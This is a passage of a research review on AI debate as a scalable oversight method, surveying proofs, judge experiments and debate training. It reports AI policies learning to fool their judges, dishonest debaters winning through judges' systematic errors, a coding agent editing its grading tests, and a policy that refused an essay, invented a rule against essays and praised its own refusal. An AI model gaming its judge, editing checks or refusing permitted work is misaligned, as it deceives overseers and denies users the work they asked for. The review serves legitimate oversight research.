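Another result, from Chen and colleagues, raises doubts about the need for debate. They object that debate relies on two equally able AI systems, one of them truthful. Their alternative uses one system and spot checks, and it works if the conclusion stays the same when a small share of the human judgments are wrong. Recent debate protocols require similar stability. In the block-sensitivity protocol, the critic doesn't need to know whether any subclaim is true. It solves a routine optimization problem and picks at random, which the judge's own software could do. So the strongest guarantee so far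 barely relies on a clever opponent finding the flaw. However, the single-system method needs an exact specification of the whole calculation at the start, whereas a defender in a debate can split claims as it goes.

### How much the judge has to read

Human judges also spend time reading. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to decide correctly. Its method resembles doubly-efficient debate. The defender records the result of every elementary step in a calculation, and the critic writes down the address of one wrong step. The judge reads the address, the recorded result and the two inputs to that step, a total of log₂(s) + 3 bits for a calculation with s steps.

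For every problem that debate can decide efficiently, the judge provably needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. For a question of a million bits, the estimate is around 20. That is close to the minimum for any question whose answer depends on all of its bits. Harder questions can take more, but if the judge's verification takes a trillion steps, the formula still gives only 43 bits. Letting the judge choose at random what to read doesn't reduce the number much.

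However, this proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and its judge is an exact computation with no human oracle. The researchers list both as open problems. If the result carries over to real debates, reading time won't limit them, but the critic will still have to find the wrong step.

### A test with language models

The proofs show what debaters would do at an equilibrium, which training might never reach. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested this for prover-estimator debate using questions from QuALITY, a reading test with long stories. Each debate began with the claim that a certain answer was correct, and a larger commercial model judged the final subclaim by majority vote over repeated checks. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The prover learned by reinforcement learning, while the estimator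 learned from the larger model's verdicts to bring its probabilities closer to the truth. The estimator had five updates for every one of the prover's, following the prover-estimator paper's advice to train it more often so that it stays close to a best response.

Training produced almost no improvement. The estimator's errors rose and fell without a clear trend, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to train for 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator assigned nearly everything a probability close to 50%.

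Guan and Hou blame an "incentive–optimization mismatch", meaning that rewards which favour honesty at equilibrium don't necessarily give gradient-based training a path to that equilibrium. They describe the problem as structural and not just a matter of scale. That is a reasonable worry, particularly since the theorem only shows that a good estimator exists, but their experiment can't establish that the problem is structural. A model that can't split a claim into relevant parts isn't really playing the game in the proof. Guan and Hou report in the abstract that the debaters converged on degenerate strategies, but the prover hardly changed and may not have learned anything. They list small models, shallow debates and weak supervision of the subclaims as limitations. They also didn't test for obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol is meant to solve.

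They recommend first making the final verdicts reliable, then getting coherent subclaims and a well-calibrated estimator, then training the two models together, and only then testing obfuscation. Block-sensitivity debate has no estimator to train, so it would avoid part of this work. It would still need a defender whose subclaims are relevant to the claim, and the small Llama models were already failing at that.

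## Experiments with AI judges that read finished debates

Most experiments on debate use a much simpler game than the ones in the proofs. Researchers prompt strong models to argue about a question with a known answer, give the transcript to another model, usually a weaker one, and count how often it reaches the right verdict. They don't train the debaters or make them split claims into subclaims. This setup is easy enough to repeat across many tasks and models, and it is directly relevant to the second test of readiness, beating simple baselines.

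### A story the judge cannot read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported an early success with long stories from the QuALITY dataset. Only the debaters could read the story. Each argued for one of two answers over three rounds and could quote from the text. Software checked every quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only the verified ones. The debaters and the strongest judge were all GPT-4-Turbo, so that judge's only disadvantage was not having the story.

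Without help, the judge was right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. Consultancy raised this to 54% and debate to 76%. A judge that read the story itself reached 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between having no help and reading the story.

The comparison with consultancy makes debate look more effective than it is. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always agreed with it would score 50%. Michael (2024) pointed out in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge agreed with the consultant about 90% of the time. Much of the 22-point difference may therefore come from the judge's tendency to agree with the consultant.

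The hidden story explains much of the rest, because a judge that hasn't read the story learns something from every genuine quotation. The judge became more accurate when Khan and colleagues let the debaters submit only quotations, and less accurate when they allowed only arguments, because the debater with the wrong answer could then lie more easily. AI judges also did best after one or two rounds. If they had benefited from watching the debaters expose each other's mistakes, the later rounds should have been the most useful, since that is when the debaters reply to each other. The debaters seem to have helped mostly by finding the relevant passages.

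This is still useful, and it could expose the leaked test questions in the example paper. But the quotation check only confirms that the quoted lines exist, and the harder questions about a research paper are usually about what the evidence means. Khan and colleagues say that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without it, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right. They also expect stronger models to have knowledge that can't be cited from any source.

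### Nine tasks, mostly with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted the judge to be less capable than the debaters, not only less informed. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't read. In five others, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the debaters and the judge saw the same text. The ninth task added images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

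On the tasks with a hidden article, debate beat both consultancy and an unaided judge, except with the weakest judge, which gained nothing over working alone. But every judge did best when it simply received the article. On the five text tasks with nothing hidden, debate again beat consultancy, but the comparison with an unaided judge was much less encouraging:

| Judge | Debate compared with the judge alone |
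|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because they are weaker than the debaters but still have some ability at the task. These judges got little or no benefit from debate. The weaker AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also failed to correct their judgments.

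To find out why debates failed, Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind read 24 transcripts in which the strongest judge had chosen the wrong side. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in eleven of those the judge itself had made a logical error. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use that information. The team suspects that this is partly because ordinary training gives models far more practice at answering questions than at judging debates, and suggests fine-tuning models as judges.

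The study also tested open consultancy, a fairer comparison in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. The consultant chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden article and 84% of the other text questions, and the judge tended to accept its choice whether it was right or wrong. In the matching version of debate, one debater chose an answer and the other had to oppose it. Judges then caught wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected more right ones. On the tasks with a hidden article, the added rejections of right choices outweighed the added catches of wrong ones, because the consultant was so rarely wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern for claims about Covid and climate. Consultancy gave AI judges larger gains than debate when the consultant was right but large losses when it was wrong, while debate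 gave steadier results.

### A critic that is free to agree

The best evidence that debate can help when nothing is hidden from the judge comes from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, added mathematics in June. In their protocol, a strong model, the proposer, writes its own solution to a problem. A second copy, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. They then exchange two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model from the same developer labels the solution correct or incorrect. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer explains its solution without a critic. Neither model has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong, so consultancy is a stronger baseline here than it was for Khan and colleagues.

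The May experiments used 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The judge saw the full problem and the proposed solution. Test cases and answer keys showed whether each solution was correct.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which is the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". Each F1 score combines how often the judge was right when it gave that verdict with the share of solutions deserving the verdict that received it. A judge that approves everything scores poorly on this measure. If 60.8% of the solutions are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

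The June results cover eight combinations of models and tasks:

| Task | Strong model / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
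| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

In the original five pairings, debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points with Gemini, 15.7 with Opus and 14.0 with the larger Qwen models on code. The difference was not significant with gpt-oss or the smaller Qwen models. Simplifying the judge's prompt raised the consultancy score for the larger Qwen models and cut debate's gain to 7.3 points, which the researchers treat as the more reliable figure. They didn't repeat the ARC experiments with the simpler prompt.

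In the three pairings where debate helped, the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Reducing false approvals matters more for training, because rewarding a model for bad work is worse than withholding a reward it deserved.

The rebuttals added little in the successful pairings, where the judge gave the same verdict after one critique as after a full debate on 94% to 99% of problems. Extra computing doesn't explain debate's advantage over consultancy, at least on code, where adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap. The gain therefore came from one independent check of the solution rather than from the exchange of rebuttals.

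The mathematics results are less favourable than the June summary suggests. Elasky and colleagues count the larger Qwen models and gpt-oss as successes because debate beat consultancy. But in all three mathematics pairings, the judge did 7 to 11 points worse after hearing the proposer defend its solution than after reading the solution alone. With gpt-oss, the judge did only about as well after a debate as after reading the solution alone. Full debate was clearly better than reading the solution alone in four of the eight combinations.

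A commenter on the June post raised two objections. One was that macro-F1 favours a judge that splits its verdicts more evenly, and a critic may cause this without the judge learning anything. The researchers calculated that this effect would account for about one point of the 14-point gain for the larger Qwen models on code. They also reported plain accuracy, which rose by 10.8 points with Gemini, 10.9 with Opus and 7.6 with the larger Qwen models on code, and by 2.5 to 5.0 points in the two mathematics pairings they count as successes. That mostly answers the objection, although the gains look smaller in accuracy than in macro-F1.

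The other objection was that the protocol isn't adversarial and "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". Elasky and colleagues agreed that it isn't adversarial. Their critic may endorse the solution, and nobody tells either side to deceive the judge. The experiment therefore measures how much a judge gains from a cooperative second opinion, whereas the 2018 case for debate was about opponents competing to win.

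### When the critic is worth listening to

According to the May paper, debate helps when the critic gives the judge a "usable advantage". This means the critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when it reads the solution alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims for itself instead of just summarizing them.

The three successful critics were all clearly better than their judges. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better, so neither could help its judge much. In every pairing, including the two in which debate failed, the strong model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage doesn't explain why only some critics succeeded.

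For the second part, the researchers reviewed samples of correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had worked through the problem itself. The successful judges did so in 78–100% of cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge's rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, and the smaller Qwen judge's fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. When a critic was present, these two judges seem to have treated their task as reporting what it said.

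The researchers call the condition a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. Both parts of the condition held in all three successes and neither held in the two failures, so the data can't show whether either part matters without the other. The successful judges were also more capable than the unsuccessful ones, and that alone may explain the results.

The June post casts doubt on the second part. In the three successful pairings, a judge with a critic scored within 3 points of the critic itself. When the critic of the larger Qwen pairing was wrong, the judge's recall, the share of solutions it labelled correctly, fell from 0.875 to 0.466. Some of this drop is to be expected, because critics make their mistakes on harder problems. Still, Elasky and colleagues now think the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's verdict, despite instructions to verify everything. The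 judge and critic also belong to the same model family and may miss the same errors.

If the judge accepts the critic's verdict without checking it, a developer could save money by dropping the judge and using that verdict directly. That would be fine with an honest critic, but the judge is there because the stronger models might not be honest, and a judge that doesn't check offers no protection against a critic that lies.

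### Wider gaps in ability

The judges in these pairings were smaller or slightly older models related to the debaters, but a near-superhuman system could be much further ahead of its supervisor. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what happens as the gap grows. They treated oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent and used Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their results. On the standard Elo scale, a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven.

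Engels and colleagues give each model one rating for general ability and a separate rating for each role in an oversight game. They assume that the role rating is flat at low levels of general ability, where the model can't play the role at all, then rises in a straight line with general ability until the model is as good as the task allows, and is flat again after that. They checked this on a version of the mathematical game Nim and then fitted it to four oversight games: Mafia (a party game of hidden roles), Debate, Backdoor Code and Wargames.

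They then used the fitted curves to study a chain of supervision, in which trusted models oversee a stronger model, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. All four rates fall further as the supervised systems get stronger.

Debate does best by a wide margin, but it still fails about half the time, so it isn't dependable. Because the four games involve different tasks, the figures don't show that an overseer judging a debate about a program would find a backdoor more often than the overseer in Backdoor Code does.

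The extrapolation also assumes that curves fitted to models available in early 2025 will hold for much stronger ones, and that a single measure of general ability can predict how well a model oversees others. Elasky and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt the second assumption. Their judges' success was more closely related to the gap between the critic's and judge's ability to check solutions, and perhaps to the judge's willingness to do its own work, than to ability to solve the problems. If these skills improve at a different rate from general ability in new models, the estimates could be too high or too low.

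### Selecting the arguments that win

All of the debaters so far followed a prompt and received no reward for winning. Current models have also had training that encourages honesty. Khan and colleagues noticed that their debaters often conceded when assigned a wrong answer, and chose questions and prompts to reduce this. Some of the honest side's advantage may come from opponents arguing weakly for the wrong answer.

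Researchers can imitate training with little compute by using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N arguments and keeps the one that another model rates most persuasive. Khan and colleagues used this and a related technique to create 20 debaters of different strengths from four language models. The judge became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did, because selection helped the dishonest consultants more. Kenton and colleagues found weaker effects. Choosing the best of four arguments didn't make their judges noticeably more accurate, and stronger debaters helped only a little, mostly when the article was hidden from the judge.

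The scalable oversight team at Arcadia Alignment, a research organisation, built a closer imitation in 2026. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique. Each question took about 52,500 model calls and cost around $500. After each exchange, a weaker open model estimated the probability that the solution was correct. From these scores, the team calculated which solution a proposer would submit if it kept the best of up to 20, while the critic kept the most damaging of up to ten critiques. The team then checked whether the submitted solution was correct, which matters more for training than the judge's accuracy.

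The main experiment had only 28 questions. Ten were programming problems from the LiveCodeBench test set, and the rest were ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and proofs in the formal language Lean. The team picked questions that Sonnet solved at least once but in no more than 60% of its attempts. When the judge's score alone decided which program to submit, the programs became more convincing but less often correct, which is a small-scale case of judge hacking. The same procedure raised accuracy on the ARC puzzles by about 20 points.

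Adding a critique generally improved accuracy and eliminated judge hacking on the programming problems. A rebuttal improved results further on programming and ARC but worsened them on the Lean proofs. On programming and ARC, the benefit was larger than that of giving the proposer the same amount of extra text for reasoning. Rebuttals may have mattered here, but not for Elasky and colleagues, because Arcadia's critic had to attack every solution, whereas Elasky's could agree. Arcadia's proposer therefore had false objections to answer even when its solution was correct.

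Selecting the critiques and rebuttals that did best with the judge did not significantly change average accuracy. This is disappointing for debate in particular, because debate differs from grading with a fixed critic in having two improving opponents compete. But estimates from so few questions are noisy, and the team says it couldn't have detected a small benefit. The team also suggests that the questions were too easy for a stronger critic to matter. According to a further analysis in a follow-up comment, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while choosing the harshest critique did little except on programming problems with rebuttals.

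One of the programming problems shows that a better verdict doesn't always mean better judging. The problem asks how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network, and the proposer's formula was wrong. A weak critique tested the formula on a centre with two points attached, where it gives 6. The critique miscalculated the true answer as 6 too, and concluded that the formula was right in that case. The judge gave the proposer a 59% chance. A critique that the team rates as strong used the same case but said that the true answer was 4, and the proposer's chance fell to zero. The true answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first point, one to return to the centre and three more on average to reach the other point. The judge was right to reject the formula, but it relied on another wrong calculation and was completely confident.

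The team repeated the experiment with 30 randomly chosen questions and saw similar trends. Letting the judge reason before answering changed little. Another limit is that the debaters couldn't reason privately, so critics often listed several false flaws before finding a real one. The team also didn't vary the debaters' prompts.

Best-of-N also only chooses among arguments the model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning changes what the model writes, and those changes carry over to new questions. A critic rewarded for confident, miscalculated counterexamples could learn to produce them against correct solutions too. Best-of-N wouldn't reveal this, because what the critic does on one question doesn't affect how it argues on the next.

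## Experiments with human judges

The original debate proposal called for a human judge. People know much less than current AI models about most technical subjects, so human judges are a better stand-in than AI judges for a supervisor that is far less capable than the AI it oversees. Researchers have run only a few experiments with human judges, and debate has helped in some of them, mostly by modest amounts.

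### Debates about stories

Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran two of the first experiments in 2022. Their participants had too little time to read a whole QuALITY story, but could read arguments for and against the possible answers, with pointers to key passages. The arguments didn't help them answer hard questions, even in the experiment with two turns of argument.

In 2023 Michael and colleagues got a better result with judges who couldn't see the story at all. They hired debaters from New York University's debate team, who could show the judge certified quotations. Michael said in his talk that judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, and that their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. Khan and colleagues later found the same advantage when AI debaters argued before human judges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes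 many of the mistakes under consultancy to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent can prevent this by quoting the passage.

These results are compatible because Parrish's team tested whether arguments helped readers at all, while Michael's team tested whether debate was better than a weak baseline, consultancy with assigned answers.

### When the judge knows the AI system's answer

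A real supervisor would often know what the AI system had concluded and expect it to be right. This can lead to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether simple forms of help let people catch an AI model's mistakes despite this bias. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right.

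In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. All could chat freely with GPT-3.5. Half first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, which amounts to a one-round debate.

In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects and earned about $840 or more. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4 and spent around 20 minutes checking it online. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking its answer.

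| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accepting the model's answer every time (both studies) | 75% |
| First study: participants before any help | 55% |
| First study: chat | 69% |
| First study: chat and two opposing arguments | 73% |
| Second study: GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
| Second study: the same, with suggested research questions | 73% |
| Online research without AI help (ten people) | 73% |

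Neither form of help gave a significant overall advantage, and no group did better than it would have by always accepting the model's answer. In the first study, the opposing arguments made participants more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, which matter most for oversight. This result is encouraging for debate, but it comes from an exploratory analysis, and each participant had only four questions.

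The research questions in the second study had no such benefit. Experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so they were a weak form of help. More worryingly, online research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including those who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. A reviewer of the example paper could make the same mistake by confirming twenty correct details and then trusting the honesty scores.

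In 72 conversations in the first study, the participant ended up with the right answer even though the model's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the participant got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Catching contradictions works on a confused model, but a competently deceptive model would give consistent answers.

A conference version of the paper, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), also reanalysed the chats from Bowman and colleagues' experiment, where people and model together had beaten either alone. On the exam questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. The gain may have come from people answering what they already knew and accepting the model's answer to everything else. That strategy stops working once the model knows everything they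 know. This evidence is indirect, because people probably also ask more about harder questions.

The conference version cautions that the null results apply to simple forms of help and are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. Recchia also co-wrote *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026), which is about debate itself. The July 2025 paper states that its authors knew of no public test in which any protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model as the consultant.

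### Ten technical topics

In October 2026 Carro, Mester and colleagues published *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with results from 507 people recruited online. The debates covered ten technical topics, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft.

Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that people have built supersonic aircraft or that nobody has built one that flies reliably. Roughly half started with the wrong belief. Participants then chose between two specific statements, one fitting each belief. In the supersonic example, these were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it only paid for research and then gave up. In debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the specific statements over three rounds, in at most 100 words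 per turn, and the participant chose again. There were no verified quotations. In consultancy, Opus argued for one assigned statement and the participant could ask it questions.

| What participants saw | People | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
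| Debate, before discussing it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Debate, before discussing it with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

The p-values are corrected for the number of tests. The p-value in the third row compares the final accuracy with guessing, because the questions before and after were different.

The main result, the 16-point gain in the second row, is statistically significant, but it is partly due to participants doing worse than guessing before the debate. Their final score of 57.6% among 92 people is not significantly better than guessing. The last two groups read the same kind of debate and answered before their discussions began, so they can serve as repeats of the experiment. In the three groups together, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Of the 324 people, 58 switched to the right answer and 25 switched to the wrong one. This 10-point gain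 is smaller but much less likely to be due to chance.

Debate probably helps people somewhat, even when nobody can verify the evidence. The researchers say their human judges gained more than those in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, although their judges also started with lower accuracy. But 58.6% accuracy on two-choice questions is far from dependable, and Barnes and Christiano's team had wanted more than 90%. In the main debate group, people who began with the wrong general belief went from 20% to 44% correct, so most of them still chose the false statement. Confidence helps identify the better judgments, but not enough. Only 28% of answers were given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, and 75% of those were right.

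The answer key is another weakness, because the researchers wrote the statements themselves and no domain experts checked them. One general statement they count as true is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, but whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ.

Consultancy did not improve accuracy, as 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Yet the group's average confidence rose from 57 to 73, a larger increase than in the main debate group. A persuasive AI system with no opponent can evidently make people more confident without making them better informed.

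However, this consultant had to argue for whichever statement it received, so the experiment doesn't answer the challenge from Recchia and colleagues. Opus 4.5 would probably have chosen the true statement most of the time if it had been free to, since GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of these questions and Gemini 3 Flash on 93% without any debate. Participants would have done much better by simply believing such an open consultant than by reading a debate, so the 2025 remark may well still hold.

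That comparison makes open consultancy look better than it is, because trusting the consultant is a good strategy only when the consultant is honest. A fair test would have to report separately how often people catch the consultant's mistakes, as Recchia's first study did.

### AI judges on the same topics

The researchers also gave the debates to AI judges, which could already answer most of the questions correctly without them. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of three other proprietary models hardly changed or rose slightly. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

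To make the AI judges more like the human ones, the researchers instructed them to hold either a true or a false general belief, which lowered their accuracy before the debate to about 50%. Debate then significantly improved the accuracy of two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50.3% to 60.1%) and GPT-4o (from 53.8% to 60.9%). This result is hard to interpret because the researchers told the judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to abandon it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

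Without the assigned beliefs, all five proprietary models were more accurate after the debate than the people were, although the paper's title suggests that people are better judges than AI models. Carro and colleagues think that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the people lacked far more of it than the models did. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic needs some advantage over the judge. The results are therefore better evidence about what the judges knew than about whether people or AI models are better at weighing arguments.

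### Mistakes that most people make

If judges make random mistakes, a developer can ask more judges and the mistakes will mostly cancel out. More judges don't help with a question that most people get wrong for the same reason, and debaters in training could learn to look for such questions. Debates that repeatedly split claims give debaters many questions to choose from. If people consistently misjudge one in 10,000 of the 970,299 end points in the earlier three-round example, a dishonest debater could win at about 97 of them.

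According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue on theoretical grounds in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. In 2025, Irving had suggested using several judges. A jury can help only if its members make different mistakes.

Carro and colleagues got their best human results by pooling judges' votes. After the experiment, they put 216 participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted each group's majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028 in both cases), which is two more correct groups after the debate than with unweighted votes.

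Most of the advantage over a single judge comes from the arithmetic of majority voting. If three people are each right 58.6% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote will be right 62.8% of the time. But voting strengthens whatever tendency the members already have, including a tendency to be wrong, so it didn't prevent the kind of error a jury is supposed to prevent. After the debate, the weighted vote was right in 86% of the groups where most members had started with the true general belief, and in only 44% of those where most had started with the false one.

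Discussion didn't help people much either. When participants discussed the debate with each other for three to ten minutes, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Discussion with two AI models, each arguing for one of the statements, raised accuracy from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

The AI jury results give some support to the idea that diversity matters. The researchers gave each panel a narrow majority with either the true or the false belief. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Among seven copies that didn't have to agree, it fell from 50.9% to 48.1% after discussion, while panels of seven drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, they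 gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

The researchers call these jury results preliminary. The mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so the improvement may not come from using different models. None of the debaters had trained to exploit the judges.

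## Experiments that train models by debate

Almost none of the debaters so far had been trained against their judge, and the third test of readiness is whether a method still works under that training. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) makes many attempts at each task, and each update makes the highly rewarded attempts more likely. If a fixed judge keeps making the same mistake, training also reinforces attempts that succeed only because of that mistake. Most of the useful evidence on this test dates from 2026.

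### How a policy learns its judge's mistakes

A judge's approval rate depends on how it treats right and wrong answers:

approval rate = accuracy × (share of right answers approved) + (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers approved)

Rewarding a model for a judge's approval is meant to make it more accurate, but the model can get the same reward by making its wrong answers more convincing. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured both effects. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered school maths problems and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. An answer format that suppressed reasoning kept its accuracy low. Before training, 21% of its answers were right. The judge approved 72% of all answers, including nearly all the right ones and 65% of the wrong ones. After training for the judge's approval, the approval rate was 94% and accuracy was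 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the judge became no easier to fool.

Other judges missed the same errors. A panel of three models from different families, which approved an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% after. The most effective remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's, which cut its approval of wrong answers from 72% to about 1%. But that judge could solve about 93% of the problems itself, and a supervisor weaker than the system it judges often won't be able to solve the problems it is judging.

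Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied ordinary requests that have no answer key. They used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. When the judges scored outputs without reasoning first, every policy trained against one ended up with high scores from that judge and low scores from gpt-oss-120b, and using larger judges only delayed this.

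When the researchers read the outputs, they found that judges that reasoned before scoring had not solved the problem, even though the large model also gave high scores to the policies trained with them. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, one policy refused, made up a rule against writing essays and added a note praising its own refusal. The large model kept rewarding such outputs even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick. The policy, a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in a public test of creative writing with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

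How soon judge hacking sets in may depend more on the judge's own quality than on its advantage over the policy. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compared two pairs of models: a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with a 3-billion judge, and a 1.5-billion policy with a 7-billion judge. The 3-billion judge was larger relative to its policy, but its policy learned to fool it 3.5 times sooner. By late in training, the 7-billion judge approved about half of all wrong answers, while the other judges in the study approved 76–99%. But Wang tested only 12 combinations, too few to separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of its advantage. In 11 of them the judge was at least as large as the policy, whereas scalable oversight is meant for judges weaker than the policy.

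Training also can't reward a flaw until the policy happens to produce it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that exploitation starts sooner when the policy initially produces flawed answers more often and when the judge accepts them more often. They saw this only on hard problems. Their training method compares several attempts at the same problem, and on a hard one the flawed answer may be the only attempt that gets any reward, so the update strongly favours it. This is bad for oversight because developers need it most on hard problems.

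Judge hacking could also lead to wider misalignment, as well as worse answers. In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the example of a coding agent that finds a way to edit the tests that grade it. If this earns a reward often enough, the agent might learn a general tendency to act as if the ends justify the means. The full paper, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), cites MacDiarmid and colleagues' *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) as evidence that reward hacking can lead to wider misalignment. Brown-Cohen and Kenton see preventing this as the main purpose of debate training. But their experiment measured accuracy in maths, so it doesn't show whether debate prevents it.

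### The first attempts

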